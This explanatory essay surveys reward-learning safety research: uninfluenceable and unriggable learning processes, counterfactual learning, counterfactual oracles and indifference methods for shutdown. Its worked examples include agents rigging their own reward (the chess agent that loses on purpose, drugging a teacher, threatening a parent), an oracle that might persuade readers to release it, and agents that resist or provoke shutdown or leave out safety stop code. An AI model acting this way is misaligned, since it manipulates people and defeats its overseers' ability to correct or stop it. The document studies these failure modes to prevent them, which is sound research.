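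## Uninfluenceable learning: the reward as a fact about the environment

To rule out influence, a designer has to decide which reward function is right in each environment, whatever the agent does there. Armstrong and colleagues write the rule that does this as η (the Greek letter eta). For an environment μ (mu) and a reward function R, the rule gives the probability that R is the right function in μ:

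P(R | η, μ)

The learning process ρ starts from histories, while η starts from environments. The agent never observes its environment directly, so it uses its prior to connect the two. After a complete history h, it updates its beliefs about the environment and averages η over them:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

A learning process is uninfluenceable for the prior ξ if some η satisfies this equation for every reward function and every complete history. The agent's actions still affect how much it learns about the reward, but not what the reward is.

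If the agent can only look at the coin on the rock, there are two environments, heads and tails, and η gives R_H in one and R_T in the other. An agent that doesn't look stays at even odds, and one that looks becomes certain, as the equation requires. If the agent can also set the coin to heads, ρ gives R_H probability 1 after it does so, although the agent has learned nothing about how the coin first landed, and no η can produce that result.

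### When the parents agree

Suppose the child believes that its parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one, so it gives BB and DD probability ½ each and BD and DB probability 0. Let η select R_B in BB and R_D in DD. If the child hears "banker" from either parent, only BB remains possible, so R_B gets probability 1. Likewise, R_D gets probability 1 if it hears "doctor". The child's ρ gives the same probabilities, so ρ is uninfluenceable for this prior.

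Even when the reward is a fact about the environment, an agent can still influence what it learns if it draws the wrong conclusions from its evidence. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah gives the example of a robot that infers that Alice likes apples if she eats an apple, and bananas if she eats a banana. The robot finds apples easier to grasp, so it throws the bananas away. Alice then eats an apple, and the robot concludes that she likes apples. If it initially considered both preferences equally likely, its probability that she likes apples rises from ½ to 1. A robot that reasoned properly would stay at ½, because Alice would have eaten the apple either way.

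Armstrong compared the 2020 framework with Everitt and Hutter's, which includes the user's reward function as a hidden variable that affects the data the agent receives. He found that in the uninfluenceable versions of both frameworks, his pair of environment and η plays the same role as their pair of environment and user's reward function. The individual parts don't match, because his environment contains more than theirs and η contains less than their reward function. In the child's case, the parents' opinions belong to the environment, and η adds only the instruction to follow them.

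### Why an uninfluenceable process is unriggable

Suppose the agent has reached the history h_m and plans to follow the policy π. Its expected final probability for a reward function R is

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × P(R | h, ρ)

If ρ is uninfluenceable, we can replace the last factor by the average of η and change the order of the sums:

Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The inner sum is the agent's expected later confidence that it is in μ. By conservation of expected evidence, this equals its present confidence, whatever it plans to do. The whole expression is therefore

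Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h_m, ξ)

The policy π has dropped out, so the agent can't change the expected result and the process is unriggable.

This result is slightly stronger than unriggability, which requires only that the average reward function be the same under every policy. Here the expected probability of each reward function is also the same under every policy, so the exception with four reward functions and a coin can't arise for an uninfluenceable process.

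### Why equal odds are not enough

The converse fails for the child who gives each of the four environments a probability of ¼. Armstrong and colleagues show this by supposing that some η produces the child's ρ and working out what η would have to do in BD.

If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", BB and BD remain, each with probability ½. But ρ says that R_B is now certain, so

½ P(R_B | η, BB) + ½ P(R_B | η, BD) = 1

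A probability can't be greater than 1, so both terms on the left must be at their maximum, and η must give R_B probability 1 in BD. If the child instead asks its father and hears "doctor", BD and DD remain and R_D is certain, so by the same reasoning η must give R_D probability 1 in BD. It can't do both, so no such η exists.

The same contradiction follows from any positive probability of BD, not just equal odds, since the child could then hear "banker" from its mother and "doctor" from its father in the same environment.

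A designer can avoid the contradiction by changing ρ so that it depends only on the mother's answer. Then η assigns R_B to BB and BD, and R_D to DB and DD. If the child asks its father, it learns nothing about its mother's answer and still considers R_B and R_D equally likely. Counterfactual learning, the subject of the next section, generalises this change.

### The uninfluenceable twin

However, Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process ρ, there is a new set of environments, a prior over them and a new learning process that is uninfluenceable for that prior. The new prior gives each observation the same probability as the old one after any history and action. The new process also has the same average reward function as ρ after each complete history.

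For the child with equal odds, the twin can use the same four environments. It differs in the reward function that η selects in each:

| Environment | Reward function that η selects | Reward when R_B pays 10 and R_D pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D | 14.5 |
| BD | 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D | 5.5 |
| DB | 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", the child is in BB or BD, and the average reward is (14.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 10. If she says "doctor", the child is in DB or DD, and the average is (5.5 − 3.5) / 2 = 1. The father's answers give the same two averages. The child's expected reward after each answer is therefore the same as under the original ρ, although the twin never gives it exactly 10 or 1.

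To get each number in the table, we start from 5.5, the child's average reward before it asks anyone. Hearing "banker" would raise this by 4.5, and hearing "doctor" would lower it by 4.5. For each environment, we add the changes that both questions would cause, including the question the child doesn't ask. In BB this gives 5.5 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 14.5, and in BD the two changes cancel, leaving 5.5.

When the child asks its mother, her answer changes the average as it should. The father's answer, still unknown, is equally likely to add or subtract 4.5, so it doesn't affect the average. Unriggability makes this work in general because it ensures that the changes from any question cancel out on average.

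The twin isn't unique. We can give BD and DB any common reward x, as long as BB gets 20 − x and DD gets 2 − x. Armstrong and colleagues also give the version with x = 0, where BB gets 2R_B, DD gets 2R_D, and BD and DB get nothing. But no x keeps all four rewards between 1 and 10, because BB's reward is at most 10 only if x is at least 10, and DD's is at least 1 only if x is at most 1. The contradiction about BD remains, and the twin avoids it by using reward functions that the designer never had in mind, including one that penalises banking.

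The general construction also changes the prior by treating the answers to different questions as independent, even if they weren't before. If the child gave BB and DD a probability of 0.4 each, and BD and DB 0.1 each, its process would still be unriggable, but the twin's prior would give each environment 0.25. A child who hears only one answer can't notice the difference, because each parent says "banker" half the time under both priors.

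Longer episodes give even more freedom in constructing a twin. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, a two-step episode has 16 complete histories but 64 environments in which the actions so far determine each observation. Each history imposes one condition on the average reward function, and the rewards can be spread over many environments.

### The ghost in the family

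A more intuitive counterpart uses only R_B and R_D. In it, the parents have no say in the matter. A ghost has already decided what the child should become, and once the child has chosen a parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer.

There are now only two environments, one in which the ghost favours banking and one in which it favours medicine. The reward function depends only on the ghost's opinion, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each opinion has probability ½, each parent says "banker" half the time, as before. The child can't tell from a single answer whether the parent gave a separate opinion or the ghost's.

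The ghost's opinion can match both parents' answers only if the two parents are equally likely to say "banker". If the mother's diary raises the probability that she says it to 0.8 and leaves the father's at 0.5, no single ghost could account for both. A diary belonging to the ghost would change both probabilities by the same amount, and the process would stay unriggable because both answers have a common cause.

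The story also depends on the child hearing only one parent. Armstrong and colleagues consider a variant in which each parent writes down an answer, and the child chooses which parent to follow and then sees both notes. If the mother wrote "banker" and the father "doctor", the child now knows that it is in BD and that its choice of parent decided its career. No η on the original four environments can give a twin, even with unusual reward functions, because η would have to select R_B in BD if the child chose its mother and R_D if it chose its father.

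But the theorem still applies, because it allows other environments. The twin needs 16 of them, all equally likely. Each specifies which pair of notes the child would see after choosing either parent. In four, the notes are the same whichever parent the child chooses. In the other twelve, the child's choice changes what its parents have already written, which is impossible by any ordinary standard. Across all 16, the child still sees each pair of notes with probability ¼. After any pair, four environments remain possible. Two of these give the middle reward of 5.5, and the other two give either 14.5 each or −3.5 each, so the average is again 10 or 1.

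### The chess agent's twin

An agent's value for a policy depends only on how likely each history is and on the average reward function after it. Both are the same for a process and its twin, so every policy has the same value under either one, and the best policy is the same. Armstrong and colleagues note this briefly, but they do not mention its awkward consequence for their chess example, in which an agent swaps its goals so that it can lose on purpose.

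The chess process is unriggable, so it has a twin. Two environments are enough to build one:

| Environment | If the agent does nothing | If the agent swaps the goals | Goal in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Heads, plays white | Tails, plays black | Make white win |
| Second | Tails, plays black | Heads, plays white | Stop white winning |

Each environment has probability ½, so the coin still lands heads half the time whatever the agent does. Each combination of coin and action leads to the same goal as in the original example, but the goal is now a fact about the environment that the agent can't affect. The swap changes how the coin lands, and so which side the agent plays. This process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still swaps and then loses on purpose.

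An ordinary coin would not behave as it does in these environments, where how it lands depends on what the agent did before the toss. If the agent's actions don't affect the coin, the chess process fails the test for the same reason as the parents in BD. On heads, the right goal would have to be both to make white win and to stop white from winning.

Armstrong and colleagues present the theorem as a close link between unriggability, an algebraic condition that is easier to check, and uninfluenceability, a condition about learning facts. It also implies that uninfluenceability gives no more protection than unriggability unless we limit the set of environments. A proof that a process is uninfluenceable is therefore only as strong as the claim that the agent could really be in the process's environments. This is an inference from the theorem, and no experiment has tested it.

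Shah came close to the same point in the Alignment Newsletter. In his example, a student, Sandra, asks her teacher, Trisha, when a project is due. Sandra doesn't know how hard each project is, but she might still steer Trisha's answers so that hard projects get more time than easy ones, while the overall mix of deadlines stays the same. He noted that this would be unriggable, and "probably" uninfluenceable too, depending on how one formalised it. The formalisation matters because it determines what counts as an environment. If an environment specifies what Trisha would answer to each question Sandra might ask, and the answers differ, then Sandra is influencing the deadline.

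### What the property leaves open

Even with a believable set of environments, an uninfluenceable η can still select the wrong reward function. A process that always selects the same reward function is uninfluenceable, because no action can change the result. A process that finds out what an adult wants and selects a reward function for the opposite is also uninfluenceable.

The household robot that could ask either the well-informed adult or the infant who answers at random shows how much this matters. Using the same rewards as before, four different choices of η give the following values:

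| Rule for the right reward function | Nominal value | Value by what the adult wants |
|---|---|---|
| What the adult says | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always cooking | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| What the infant says | 0.60 | 0.225 |
| The opposite of what the adult says | 0.50 | −0.25 |

All four rules are uninfluenceable. In the last row, the robot walks to the adult, listens to the answer and then does the wrong job every time, yet its nominal value is the same as in the first row. A designer can't use the nominal value to choose between the rules. Always cooking, which involves no learning, has the highest nominal value.

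The guards in *Learning and manipulating learning* raise the same issue less obviously. If chance picks which of the two guards answers and the AI system accepts the answer, the system does learn something. Hearing "cake" means that either a truthful guard has said what people prefer or a liar has said the opposite, which rules out two of the four possibilities. But each guard is equally likely to answer, so the system ends up with the wrong goal half the time. The post treats how an agent learns and what it learns as separate questions. It also argues that observable facts alone can't establish what people prefer, so someone has to supply the link between facts and preferences, which is η in an uninfluenceable process.

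In 2021 the researcher Koen Holtman raised a more serious objection in a comment on the post. He agreed that learning a reward function with a person in the loop has pitfalls, and he liked the paper's approach of defining safety properties mathematically. But he thought this route was "most likely a dead end", because the property doesn't produce the effect its name suggests.

His example is a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles over the whole episode. The learning process gives this function probability 1 after every history. Holtman observed that the process is unriggable, and it is also uninfluenceable, since η can select the same function in every environment. Yet the agent has a strong incentive to make the teacher smile by any means, so a powerful agent can still gain by manipulating the teacher's mind, for example with injected drugs.

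Holtman suggested that researchers would need to add further constraints, perhaps with models that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment. He pointed to Everitt and Hutter's causal models and to his own work on counterfactual planning. He also argued for considering constraints on the environment before constraints on how the agent learns. In his view, the problem arises wherever something indirect, such as a person's answer, defines the reward, whether or not the agent uses machine learning.

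The objection doesn't contradict what Armstrong and colleagues prove. They claim that an agent can't manipulate an uninfluenceable learning process. Drugging the teacher doesn't manipulate this one, because the smile function had probability 1 from the start. The agent would behave the same way if a programmer had written the function by hand. The problem is the choice of reward function, which the blog post explicitly leaves for later.

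But the objection does show that the property is easy to misread. The 2020 paper introduces the problem as an agent manipulating a person in order to manipulate its own learning. Uninfluenceability removes that motive but not any other the agent may have for manipulating the person. Holtman's conclusion that the route is a dead end seems too strong, since his example shows only that the property isn't sufficient, and he said he might still want it alongside others. Another reader in the thread made the related point that an agent with no wish to manipulate the process would be better than a process the agent can't manipulate. The paper's authors did not reply to Holtman in the thread.

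Holtman also worried that if people's answers in the real world plainly depend on what the agent does, an agent whose prior rules this out may hold very strange beliefs, which could make it unsafe or inefficient. He couldn't find a clear toy example of this. The twin with the notes has strange beliefs on a small scale, since it relies on a child whose choices can rewrite what its parents have already written. Those beliefs do no extra harm there, because the twin expects the same observations and acts the same way. They could do harm if the child learned something that the twin's prior got wrong, such as whether the two parents had talked to each other.

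A designer who accepts these limits still has to specify η before the agent starts. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that this requires settling a great deal rigorously. Even "follow what a parent says" would need definitions of "parent" and "asking" that connect the words to the right things in the world. This is known as the symbol grounding problem, and the 2020 paper does not solve it.

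## Counterfactual learning

A designer with a riggable learning process can repair it without changing what counts as evidence. Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process becomes uninfluenceable if the agent takes as correct the reward function it would have learned by following some fixed policy. They start with three instructions that a designer might give a new agent about an envelope:

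- Maximise the reward function that someone wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximise the reward function that will be in this envelope in an hour's time.
- Maximise the reward function that would have been in this envelope in an hour's time if we had not switched you on.

An agent that obeys the first instruction can only find out what is in the envelope. Under the second, it can write down whichever function is easiest to maximise and put that in. The third also concerns the future, but the agent can't influence which function counts. It can still write its own note, but it learns nothing from the note about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. If it can work that out early, for instance from what the writer was planning, it no longer needs the envelope.

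### The formula

The third instruction combines a learning process (read the envelope and follow it) with a default policy (stay switched off). The general version takes any learning process ρ and any default policy π. For each environment μ, it defines

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h′ P(h′ | π, μ) × P(R | h′, ρ)

To use the formula, we pick one environment and work out the probability of each complete history h′ there under the default policy. We then average the probabilities that ρ gives to R after these histories, weighting each by the probability of its history. The agent's real actions do not enter the calculation.

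The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages again, using what it has learned from its real history h:

P(R | h, ρ_π) = Σ_μ P(R | η_π, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

This is the definition of an uninfluenceable process, with η_π linking environments to reward functions. The new process ρ_π is therefore uninfluenceable whatever ρ was like. So ρ_π is also unriggable, and an agent maximising its value never sacrifices reward with certainty.

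*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) had already described a version for a single event, such as a person's choice between two reward functions. The agent may be able to bias the real choice, so Armstrong replaces it with the probability that the person would have made that choice under the default policy, given what the agent knows about the initial state of the world. He proves that the agent can't shift this probability in expectation, because nothing it does can change the initial state.

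### Asking the mother by default

If the child's default policy is to ask its mother, only her answer counts, so η_π selects R_B in BB and BD, and R_D in DB and DD.

A child that is certain of BD now knows that R_B is correct before it asks anyone. Under the original ρ, it had to hear its mother say "banker" first, and would incur a penalty of 1 to do so. Now it can ask its father and avoid the penalty, and R_B is still correct even though he says "doctor". A child that is certain of DD knows that R_D is correct and can't put off the bad news by refusing to ask.

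When the parents usually agree, the father's answer is evidence about what the mother would have said. For example, the prior might be 0.4 for BB, 0.1 for BD, 0.1 for DB and 0.4 for DD. If the father says "banker", BB and DB remain, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The mother would say "banker" only in BB, so R_B has probability 0.8. Under the original ρ, the father's answer would have made R_B certain.

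To see how this affects the child's behaviour, suppose it chooses a career after asking. R_B gives a reward of 10 if it becomes a banker, R_D gives 1 if it becomes a doctor, and each gives 0 for the other career. If the child asks nobody, R_B and R_D are equally likely under either process.

| Question | Value under the original process | Value under the counterfactual process |
|---|---|---|
| Ask nobody | 5 | 5 |
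| Ask the father | 5.5 | 5 |
| Ask the mother | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The father's answer is worth nothing to the counterfactual child, even though it is right 80% of the time, because the child goes into banking whatever he says. If he says "doctor", R_B still has probability 0.2, so the expected reward is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for banking and only 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for medicine. The mother's answer raises the child's expected reward by 0.5, so if asking her reduces it by more than that, the child becomes a banker without asking either parent. This is an ordinary decision under uncertainty, and the child isn't steering what it learns. But a designer who wanted the child to ask before acting might still be disappointed, because the larger reward determines the child's choice whenever it is unsure.

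Under counterfactual learning, the mother's diary no longer makes the process riggable. If the diary favours banking, the expected probability of R_B is 0.8 whichever parent the child asks next.

### Why tampering with the mother stops paying

Suppose the child can also threaten its mother, who will then say "banker" whatever she thinks. Each environment now specifies her replies to a plain question and to a threat. If the original ρ accepts any answer from her, a threat makes R_B certain and is worth 10, while a plain question is worth 5.5.

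The counterfactual child's default is to ask the plain question. If it threatens her instead, it hears "banker" in every environment, so it can't rule any of them out. R_B stays at ½, and the child's best option is banking, with a value of 5. This is 0.5 less than it would get by asking plainly, because the answer to a threat is uninformative. If the child has already asked plainly, a threat changes nothing.

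*Learning and manipulating learning* applies the same fix to the two-guard example, so that the AI system should follow what the truthful guard would have said if the system had asked him at once. A system that is 98% sure the red guard is honest, and certain that he would say "cake", then gives cake a probability of 98%. Neither ending the investigation early nor taking control of the red guard would lower that probability.

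The agent still has a reason to collect evidence, and it might do so in ways nobody wants. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses a similar design with causal diagrams and gives the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. If a threat made the mother give her honest answer sooner, the counterfactual child could gain by threatening her.

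### Choosing the default

If the default policy is to ask the father instead, η_π selects R_D in BD. The correct career is then medicine, although the child's ρ, environment and beliefs are unchanged.

| Default policy | BB | BD | DB | DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | R_B | R_B | R_D | R_D |
| Ask the father | R_B | R_D | R_B | R_D |
| Toss a coin to choose a parent | R_B | even odds | even odds | R_D |
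| Ask nobody | even odds | even odds | even odds | even odds |

All four defaults give an uninfluenceable process, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer any of them. With the coin toss, a child that is certain of BD stays at even odds permanently, because it has nothing left to find out. The last row holds if, as in the gridworld version, ρ gives even odds when the child hasn't asked anyone. A child with the last row's default never learns anything about its career.

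Armstrong describes two standard counterfactuals. In the first, the agent is inactive. This suits the envelope, because somebody writes in it whether or not the agent is on, but it doesn't suit the parents, who speak only when the child asks. In the second, the agent follows a script dedicated to learning which reward function the person wants. The agent only needs to predict the script's result, so it doesn't have to carry out the script.

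He says the method requires a "reasonable default policy", but the formula accepts any policy. If the default were to threaten the mother, η_π would select R_B in every environment, and the learning process would still be uninfluenceable. The construction prevents the agent from steering its learning, but it also makes any steering in the default policy permanent.

### Inferring what never happened

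A counterfactual agent may have to infer the result of an action it never took. If its prior is wrong, it can be confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the child believes its parents always agree and assigns probability ½ each to BB and DD, but the true environment is DB. It asks its father, hears "banker" and becomes certain of R_B. It sees no reason to ask its mother, who would have said "doctor".

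Everitt and colleagues say that an agent can learn to estimate the counterfactual if the mechanisms that produce the reward function are learnable and work the same way in the real world as in the one the default policy would have produced. This approach doesn't require the designer to specify how people's feedback relates to what they truly want, whereas inferring their true goal directly does. They add that the calculation can take a lot of computing power.

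However, experience can't settle every counterfactual. Suppose the father says "banker". A child with a prior of ¼ on each environment still gives R_B a probability of ½, while a child that believes in the ghost becomes certain of R_B, because it believes the mother would have given the same answer. Data from one-question episodes can't show which child is right. Armstrong's definition allows any world model that gives every history the right probability, so the designer must choose between the two children's models.

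The choice of default can undo the repair. If the chess agent's default is "do nothing", it still swaps sides and loses on purpose. It would have to play properly if a swap didn't affect how the coin lands, because the correct goal would then always match the side it plays. But in the environments of its uninfluenceable twin, a swap changes how the coin lands, and the correct goal is a win for the side the agent would have played without the swap.

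### What counts as asking

In the gridworld version, Armstrong and colleagues write the default policy as three moves east. The first two take the agent to its mother, and the third takes it into a wall, which ends the episode. The policy can be specified exactly because the programmer has fixed where the mother stands, what happens when the agent enters her square, and what her answer means.

Outside a grid, the agent could exploit a loose definition of "asking". The question "What should I become?" might get either answer, while "You do want me to be a banker, don't you?" might always get a yes. If both count as asking, the agent has two possible defaults, and the second selects R_B in every environment. An agent that can choose between them while maximising reward will choose the second, which rigs its learning even if it never speaks to its mother. The guarantee doesn't cover this case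 because the formula assumes that π is a fixed rule for choosing actions.

### Corrections that arrive later

The counterfactual method also makes it harder for a person who stays involved to correct the agent. Suppose the mother would have said "banker" when the child first asked. After a year she sees that the child makes its money by cheating customers, and she tells it to become a doctor. The child stays at the bank because the default policy was to ask one question and stop, and under that policy she would never have seen the cheating or changed her mind.

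Everitt and colleagues mention this drawback in general terms, saying that the agent may ignore a real update if the user would not have made it under the default policy. Armstrong similarly says the method is no use if people want their decisions to control the agent in the actual world. A longer default, in which the child works for a year and then reports back, would take account of some later corrections, but only those that a child following the default would have received, and the agent would find them harder to predict.

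### The counterfactual oracle

In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. Its answers could still affect the world, for example by persuading readers to release it or by making a prediction that comes true because people believe it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes an oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. Armstrong and colleagues regard this as a version of counterfactual learning, although the oracle learns an answer rather than a goal.

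With a small probability, a random event hides the answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. An automated system then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. The reward is

I_E × S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity being predicted, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². The expected score is highest when o equals the average value of F in the cases where nobody reads the answer. The oracle gets no reward for an answer that persuades people to release it, because people can act on an answer only when the reward is 0.

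Armstrong and O'Rourke tested counterfactual learning with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the predictions, the companies made profits of 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people did read them, each company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network learned only from erasures, the cases where nobody read its predictions. Its error fell to zero in those cases, but not when people read the predictions.

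If the oracle earned reward for predictions that people read, its best answer for this company would be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. That prediction would be exactly right because people reading it would raise the profit by 75%. The oracle earns no reward for predictions that people read, so it has no reason to raise the profit this way.

Unlike the counterfactual child, the oracle doesn't have to infer everything about its counterfactual from its prior, because erasures sometimes happen and give it data. But relying on real erasures limits the questions people can ask. To ask whether a medical treatment works, they must be willing to test it after an erasure, when they haven't seen the answer. They also can't ask a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Contest*, a post that offered $1,000 for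 good questions to ask an oracle, concedes that the answer may mean nothing to the people who read it, since it is "about another world, that we don't inhabit".

In the discussion thread *problems with counterfactual oracles*, several readers doubted that the design was as safe as it looked. The scoring system has to withstand manipulation by a very capable oracle, and no one may read the answer to check it. The oracle must also optimise only for its current question. If it also optimised for the success of later copies of itself on similar questions, it might still try to escape. Another reader worried that if erasures were rare, the oracle would learn slowly and might produce a dangerous message by chance before it had learned much. Others replied that the chance was negligible, because nothing in the training favours such messages.

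*Underspecification of Oracle AI* says that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, depending on which counterfactual the designer uses and how the trained model represents it internally. It adds that the counterfactuals people have some idea how to implement are less safe than some that nobody yet knows how to implement.

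## Compensating the agent: algebraic repair and indifference methods

A designer can also leave the learning process in place and add a correction to the reward, so that the agent gains nothing by steering it. In an appendix to the 2020 paper, Armstrong and colleagues do this by adding a reward function to whichever one the agent learns. The older indifference methods mostly adjust the agent's score, for instance by adding a number to it when the agent's goal changes.

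### Restoring the average

The algebraic repair works one action at a time. The designer chooses a default policy and works out the average reward function the agent would end up with by following that policy from the current history h_m. The designer then works out the same average for the case where the agent first takes some action a. The correction is the difference:

T(h_m a) = e(h_m) − Σ_o P(o | h_m a, ξ) × e_ρ(h_m a o)

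Here e(h_m) is the average before the action, including earlier corrections, and e_ρ(h_m a o) is the original process's average after the action and the observation o. If ρ would give a reward function R some probability, the repaired process gives that probability to R + T instead. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the repaired process is unriggable, but they do not simulate it.

In one example, an agent has two actions. The first forces the reward function to be R, and the second lets a fair coin pick R or R′. The default is the first action, so the average reward function before the agent acts is R. The second action would change the average to ½R + ½R′, so its correction is the difference, ½R − ½R′.

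| What happens | Original reward function | Repaired reward function |
|---|---|---|
| First action | R | R |
| Second action, coin picks R | R | 1.5R − 0.5R′ |
| Second action, coin picks R′ | R′ | 0.5R + 0.5R′ |

The last two rows average to R, as they should. But 1.5R − 0.5R′ is a goal that nobody proposed. If R rewards earning money and R′ rewards treating patients, the agent loses half a point for every point that R′ would give it for treating patients. The weights in a repaired function always add up to 1, but some may be negative.

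Negative weights also weaken the guarantee that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty, because the guarantee covers only the reward functions that the repaired process can select. Suppose the agent has learned 1.5R − 0.5R′ and must choose between a clinic, worth 6 under R and 10 under R′, and an office, worth 5 under R and 0 under R′. The clinic is better under both original functions, but the agent chooses the office because the clinic scores 9 − 5 = 4 under the repaired function and the office scores 7.5.

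The repair works well for the child who is certain that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor". If the default is to ask the mother, the average beforehand is R_B. Asking the father would lead to R_D, so the correction for asking him is R_B − R_D. Adding this to R_D gives R_B, so the child pursues banking whichever parent it asks. When asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, the child asks its father and scores 10 instead of 9.

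The correction also improves the household robot with levers. If the robot's default policy never visits a lever, the correction cancels a lever's effect, and the robot keeps the even mixture of cooking and washing whether or not it visits one. Cooking and stopping is then worth 0.45, while a trip to the cooking lever lowers the value to 0.30.

The repair prevents rigging but not influence. When the child considers all four combinations of answers equally likely, asking either parent gives the same average, so the correction is zero. The child can still choose which parent to ask, and that choice decides its career whenever the parents disagree. The correction is also zero for the chess agent, which still swaps its goals and loses on purpose.

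It also uses the father's answer when counterfactual learning would ignore it. Suppose the child has read the diary that favours banking, so its mother says "banker" with probability 0.8 and its father with probability 0.5. If asking the mother is the default, the correction for asking the father is 0.3R_B − 0.3R_D. If he says "banker", the child gets 1.3R_B − 0.3R_D, worth 12.7. If he says "doctor", it gets 0.3R_B + 0.7R_D, worth 3.7. The average is 8.2, the same as for asking the mother, but his answer gives no evidence of what she would have said.

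### What indifference methods are for

Indifference methods were developed for a different problem, getting an agent to accept being switched off or given a new goal. Armstrong's 2017 paper on these methods notes that a designer can apply them without fully understanding the agent's reward function, and groups them by three goals.

The first goal is to make the reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to change the event's probability. If the agent can't bias the event, the designer can weight two reward functions by its probability. If the agent can bias it, the designer needs a substitute, such as whether the event would have happened under a default policy. Another substitute lets people keep control in the actual world. For example, suppose a button should give the agent R_1 when someone presses it and R_0 otherwise. With a tiny probability, a quantum event presses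 the button, and with an equally tiny probability, another blocks it. The agent earns R_1 only if the first event occurs and R_0 only if the second does.

An agent that finds the button down can't tell who or what pressed it. It knows that nothing blocked the button, so it pursues R_1, the only reward it can earn. It has no reason to influence the person, who can't affect either quantum event. The drawback is that the agent prepares for unlikely cases, devoting half its effort to the case where something blocks the press even if it knows that the person is about to press the button.

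The second goal is effective disbelief, which makes an agent act as if an event will never happen. The designer multiplies the reward by the probability that the event did not occur. Suppose a bet on a fair coin wins 1 on tails and loses 1,000 on heads. An ordinary agent refuses it because it loses 499.5 on average. If the loss on heads doesn't count, the bet is worth 0.5 on average and the agent accepts. This works only for events whose probability the agent can't change. Otherwise an agent with positive rewards would gain by preventing the event, because its rewards count only if the event doesn't happen.

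The third goal is seamless transition, in which an agent pursues R wholeheartedly until some moment and then pursues R′. Adding up R before the switch and R′ after it doesn't achieve this, because the agent would neglect R's long-term prospects and prepare for R′ before the switch.

### The compensation formula

For a seamless transition, Armstrong pays the agent a single correction at the moment of the switch:

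C = V*(R) − V(R′)

V*(R) is the most reward the agent could expect from then on if it kept R, and V(R′) is the reward it expects under R′. Suppose the household robot is cooking and its owner is about to switch it to washing.

| Situation | Expected from cooking | Expected from washing | Correction | Total after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washing is harder | 10 | 4 | +6 | 10 |
| Washing is easier | 10 | 15 | −5 | 10 |
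| Robot first improves the oven | 12 | 4 | +8 | 12 |

Without the correction, the robot in the first row would give up anything less than 6 to avoid the switch, and in the second row it would give up anything less than 5 to bring it about. With the correction, the robot neither gains nor loses from the switch. In the third row, improving the oven still earns the full reward, so the robot cooks as if it would never have to stop. Once the owner has switched it, no later action changes the correction, so the robot does its best at washing.

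A fixed bonus would not keep the agent indifferent to shutdown. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) proved in *Corrigibility* that if the bonus for shutting down is too low, the agent will give up some utility to keep people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will give up some utility to get them to press it. An agent that wants to be shut down but can't reach the button might even do harm deliberately to provoke its programmers into pressing it. The right bonus also changes with the agent's prospects, so the formula has to recalculate it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) adds that if the bonus equals only what the agent expects once it has reached the button, the agent may still gain by taking a route around it.

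Some agents that learn by trial and error also need a correction when a person overrides their next action. Q-learning doesn't, because it updates on the best available next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa updates on the action the agent actually takes, so an override distorts what it learns. If the agent would have taken an action valued at 10 and the person forces one valued at 2, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the correction is 0.1 × 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 0.72. Adding this to the update makes the agent learn as if nobody had intervened. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that such guarantees depend on the particular algorithm and hold only in the limit of learning.

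### No motive to keep the switch working

Arbital's *Utility indifference* requires an agent that neither prevents nor causes a press of the switch, and that preserves the switch even when it could rewrite itself. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, proved that compensation fails to make the agent preserve the switch.

In their example, an agent writes software for heavy building machinery. It can make the machines stop safely on command, but doing so slightly sets back the building work. The agent builds until its programmers switch it to a reward function for shutting down safely. The numbers below are illustrative.

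| Plan | Expected from building | Expected from shutting down | Correction | Total after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the command | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Machines ignore the command | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The correction compensates the agent for the damage, so the agent leaves out the safety code to save 1. It would do this however small the saving and however large the damage. A LessWrong page on *utility indifference* traces a flaw in an earlier version of the formula to the minus sign in front of the second utility function. As the table shows, that sign is dangerous because anything that lowers the agent's expected utility after the switch raises its compensation by the same amount.

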